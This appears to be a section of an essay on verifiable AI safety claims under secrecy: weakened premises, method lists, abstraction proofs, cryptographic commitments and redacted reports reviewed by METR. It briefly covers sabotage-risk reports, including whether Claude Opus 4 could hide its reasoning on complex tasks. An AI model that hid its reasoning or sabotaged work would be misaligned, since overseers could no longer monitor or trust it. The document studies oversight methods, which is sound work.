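The choice of limit can reveal the true value, for example when a developer sets the limit at a fixed multiple of that value. *Fine-Tuning Integrity* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) avoids this by having the verifier set the limit on a fine-tuning update, based on a contract or a regulation. The limit then reflects what the customer wanted, and a reader learns only that the update met it.

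In the paper's norm test, loosening the limit on an update's norm can also weaken the test itself. The test uses 4 ln(1/δ)/limit² random projections of the update, where δ is the allowed chance of error. With δ = 0.005, raising the limit from 1 to 4 cuts the number of projections from 22 to 2. The chance of catching an update that is twice the limit and spread over many weights then falls from about 52% to 13%. A customer who accepts a looser limit should therefore set the number of projections separately.

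### Is a vaguer premise too hard to refute?

The most serious objection to weakening a premise is that vaguer statements are harder to prove wrong. If an auditor measures L = 1.4, that disproves "L is at most 1" but not "L is at most 1.7".

W still guarantees P, so anything that refutes P also refutes W. For example, a customer who finds a change of length 0.2 that alters the label has refuted both "L is at most 1" and "L is at most 1.7". Evidence that refutes the tighter premise but not the looser one doesn't refute the guarantee. But a developer who makes a small false statement about L may have made worse mistakes elsewhere, and a looser statement gives readers fewer chances to notice.

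This reply needs a proof that W guarantees P, which safety arguments about language models rarely have. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's safety arguments. In one, Anthropic claimed that its model Claude Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR asked for more detail about which tasks counted as complex and suggested stating the length of task that the claim covered. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on the later Claude Opus 4.6, again found few falsifiable predictions about the long tasks that the model could complete. The main evidence for an upper limit on the model's autonomy was a small survey of Anthropic's employees.

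A developer could meet these criticisms while revealing little about training. For example, the claim "The model fails at most software tasks that take a person over eight hours" describes only what the model can do, and it would be easy to refute if it were false. Keeping training methods secret is therefore a poor reason for making a safety claim vague.

### Name a class of methods

A developer can say "We used A, B or C", as in the earlier example of three private training methods. The proof must then work for every method listed, because the reader doesn't know which one was used. If the reader considers k methods equally likely, log2(k) bits stay hidden. Unlike replacing the premise with a property of the weights, listing alternatives also works for claims about training.

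The guarantee can then be only as strong as that of the weakest method in the set. Suppose those three methods have total privacy losses μ of 1.0, 1.3 and 2.0. A developer who used the first but names all three can promise only 2.0. If a record is equally likely to be in or out of the data, the best possible guess about which is right 69% of the time when μ is 1.0 and 84% of the time when it is 2.0. Naming all three would keep 1.58 bits of information about the method secret, but it would give patients a noticeably weaker promise.

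Even that may overstate the secrecy, since a list hides little if most developers use the same method on it. If readers give the three methods chances of 90%, 5% and 5%, the statement leaves only 0.57 bits of uncertainty about which one was used. A longer list makes no difference to an auditor who can identify the method from the weights. The developer should therefore list methods that are all in common use and hard to distinguish by inspecting the weights.

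Including an unpublished method in a list also means naming it. Describing the class by a shared condition avoids this. For example, a single matrix condition covers several kinds of Lipschitz layer. A sceptic may complain that refuting "A, B or C" means ruling out all three. The developer can respond with a zero-knowledge proof that its committed training records match at least one of the three recipes, though the proof would be longer than for a single recipe.

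### Certify a smaller network that covers the real one

*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes a proof in two parts. One part shows that a smaller, simplified network has the required property. The other shows that, for every allowed input, the smaller network's range of possible outputs contains the real network's output. Together they prove the property for the real network.

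For example, the toy network from the section on interval bounds adds h1 = x1 + x2 and h2 = x1 − x2, which are both positive near (0.5, 0.2). For ε = 0.1, h2 lies between 0.1 and 0.5. The smaller network leaves out h2 and outputs h1 plus any number in that range. Since h1 is at least 0.5, this output is at least 0.6, which proves that the original network's output stays above 0.55.

The smaller network can't be used to prove that the total stays above 0.7, because it allows an output of 0.6 at (0.4, 0.1). The real network outputs 0.8 there, so the counterexample is spurious. The method then makes the smaller network larger and more precise, and tries again. It writes the two proofs only after a verifier has succeeded, so the search can use a fast verifier that can't produce proofs.

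Elboher and colleagues work out one version in detail, in which the software merges neurons with similar ranges and adds the merged neurons' contribution to the next layer as an interval. Proofs can grow exponentially with the number of neurons in a network, so the researchers expect the smaller network to have much shorter proofs. They have not yet implemented the method or measured the savings.

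The premise that a small network covers the real one is much weaker than a list of the real weights. In the toy case, h2 could be x1 − x2, a constant 0.3 or any other function that stays between 0.1 and 0.5. But the smaller network keeps the remaining neurons' weights unchanged, so a reader of the toy version can see that h1 has weights 1 and 1. The harder the property is to prove, the more of the real network the refined version is likely to contain. The stated intervals also show how widely the omitted neurons vary, which could be evidence of interval training.

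A more basic objection is that whoever checks the covering proof needs the original network. Elboher and colleagues wanted to make proofs shorter and more reliable, not to keep networks secret. A developer could still publish the smaller network with its proof and have an auditor check that the smaller network covers the original. This check uses interval arithmetic and no search, so it may also suit a zero-knowledge proof.

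That check is necessary. In the paper's example, the merging rule gives the output neuron an interval from −0.55 to −0.45, but the version written for the verifier uses −0.05 to 0.45. With the merged neurons gone, that version would output at least 0.6 for an input where the real network outputs 0.2. It doesn't cover the real network, so a proof about it wouldn't apply to the real network.

### Hide the premise behind a commitment

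With a commitment, the developer can keep a strong premise and hide the values in it. The public statement becomes "The weights behind this commitment satisfy W." The robustness proofs of Zhong and colleagues hide the weights this way.

The same approach can hide t when the conclusion is about training. The patients' group needs the claim "the run behind this commitment was private and produced these weights". The weaker claim "some private run could have produced these weights" is worthless. The commitment ties the first claim to one particular run, provided the developer also proves that this run produced the model it serves.

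The main drawback is computing time. For the digit networks of Zhong and colleagues, making a proof took roughly 500 to 700 times as long as the bounding calculation alone. Outsiders also can't inspect the hidden model, so they may not notice a flaw in the conditions, such as the missing label check in *FairProof*.

A commitment keeps the values private but makes the conditions public, so anyone can look for errors in the conditions. A reader who can check that a statement is true also has less need to be able to refute it. A commitment is therefore much easier to defend against the charge of vagueness than a loosened number, as long as experts actually read the conditions.

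### Show the full premise only to an auditor

Many premises are too complicated for a cryptographic proof. The developer can instead show the full argument to an auditor and publish a redacted version. For everyone else, the premise becomes that an auditor read the evidence and agrees.

Anthropic redacted parts of a 2025 report arguing that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. It said it had removed text that would increase the risk of misuse or reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit (Anthropic, 2025). It gave METR and an internal review team the full text and asked both to comment on the redactions.

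The redacted passages were largely process premises. According to METR, they covered how Anthropic filters training data, how it trains models, how its models differ across generations and how far its internal research had progressed. METR considered how much was redacted, the reasons given, the balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's, and whether any missing text affected METR's disagreements with the report. It found the redactions small and reasonable. The public version marks where each one was made.

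Only two of the missing details mattered to METR's assessment: an estimate of how much more effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) Anthropic had used to train Opus 4, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR asked Anthropic to summarise them. The final report says that Anthropic shared this information with METR, but it does not give the estimate itself.

An auditor can also find that private evidence weakens the public argument. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to its predecessor, in training and capabilities, for the older model's good behaviour to be reassuring. METR learned privately how the scale and training had changed, ran its own tests, and thought the differences might be too large for strong reassurance. Readers of the public report could not have reached that conclusion themselves.

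The redactions in that report were again modest. Anthropic removed five passages, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR noted that one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and that Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside.

The arrangement came under more strain in November 2026. METR had spent eleven weeks studying how fast Anthropic was improving its models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that the pace had about doubled, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Some of the redactions are hard to describe without revealing what they hide. Infobae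 says the public has to trust METR's judgement more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining exactly what drives the speedup would be commercially damaging and could show others how to go faster. That is a serious reason, since faster progress elsewhere would add to the risks that METR studies. But any company with a valuable method would give the same reason, and outsiders can't tell how much of the missing evidence it covers.

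An earlier statement by Anthropic shows why somebody needs to compare the two versions. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97. The public statement was firmer than the private one and did not follow from it, so it was not a weakening. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

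The same August report left out one incident. Anthropic had asked one of its own models to review a draft, and the model wrote that the report could have included a more abstract account of the incident. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the model's criticisms fair. If the model was right, there was a usable W between full disclosure and silence, and Anthropic didn't look hard enough for it.

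Another premise is that the auditor is independent. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies could not veto publication, but they could withdraw silently before approving the use of their private information, so a company with something bad to hide could have left without the public knowing. METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it set a fairly high bar for challenging them, partly because its work depends on good relationships with the companies. METR stands by its findings and, to its credit, is open about these limits.

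The strongest argument for using an auditor is that at least one person with a reason to refute the full premise can still do so. That is much better than a redacted report that nobody outside has read in full. An audit works best when the redactions are few, the developer marks each one, and the auditor is free to say which of them mattered. The developer could also publish a cryptographic commitment to the unredacted report, so that a second auditor or a court could later confirm that it was reading the same text as the first auditor.

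### The seven cases compared

A developer can combine these methods. The hospital could state a property of the weights, let the clinic choose the radius, and commit to the weights so that the patients' group can check the result. For each case, the table gives the weakest replacement that still works. For filtered data, that replacement is a test result that supports a different argument.

| Case | Usual premise | Weakest usable replacement | What still leaks | Cost |
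| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interval-bound training | The network's interval bounds, often with the training method | A sound verifier proved the label at the radius the customer needs | Probably certified training, unless the radius is small | Longer verification, and trust in whoever ran it |
| Lipschitz-constrained layers | Every layer uses a named construction | One upper bound on L for the whole network | Radii too large for an ordinary network | A smaller radius once the bound has no room to spare |
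| Randomised smoothing | The noise level σ, often with matching noise in training | Certified at the radius the customer needs, with σ left out | Hints about σ from ordinary accuracy | Many runs per image, and a small chance of a false certificate |
| Privacy and poisoning | The full settings of the training run | For privacy, a rounded-up total loss; for poisoning, an auditor's confirmation | Clipping and noise for privacy; probably a short run for poisoning | A weaker promise, and a proof or audit of the run |
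| Fine-tuning from a base model | An update of the exact rank used in training | A looser limit that the customer sets | The base model, and often the type of fine-tuning | A larger proof, and more room for harmful changes |
| Filtered pretraining data | The topics, classifier and threshold of the filter | A test showing that the model lacks the knowledge | The subject of the test | Little assurance about untested questions or stronger attacks |
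| Robustness with hidden weights | The weights themselves | A zero-knowledge proof about committed weights | The architecture, the bounding method and the fact that it succeeded | Minutes of computing per input, and hidden values that outsiders can't inspect |
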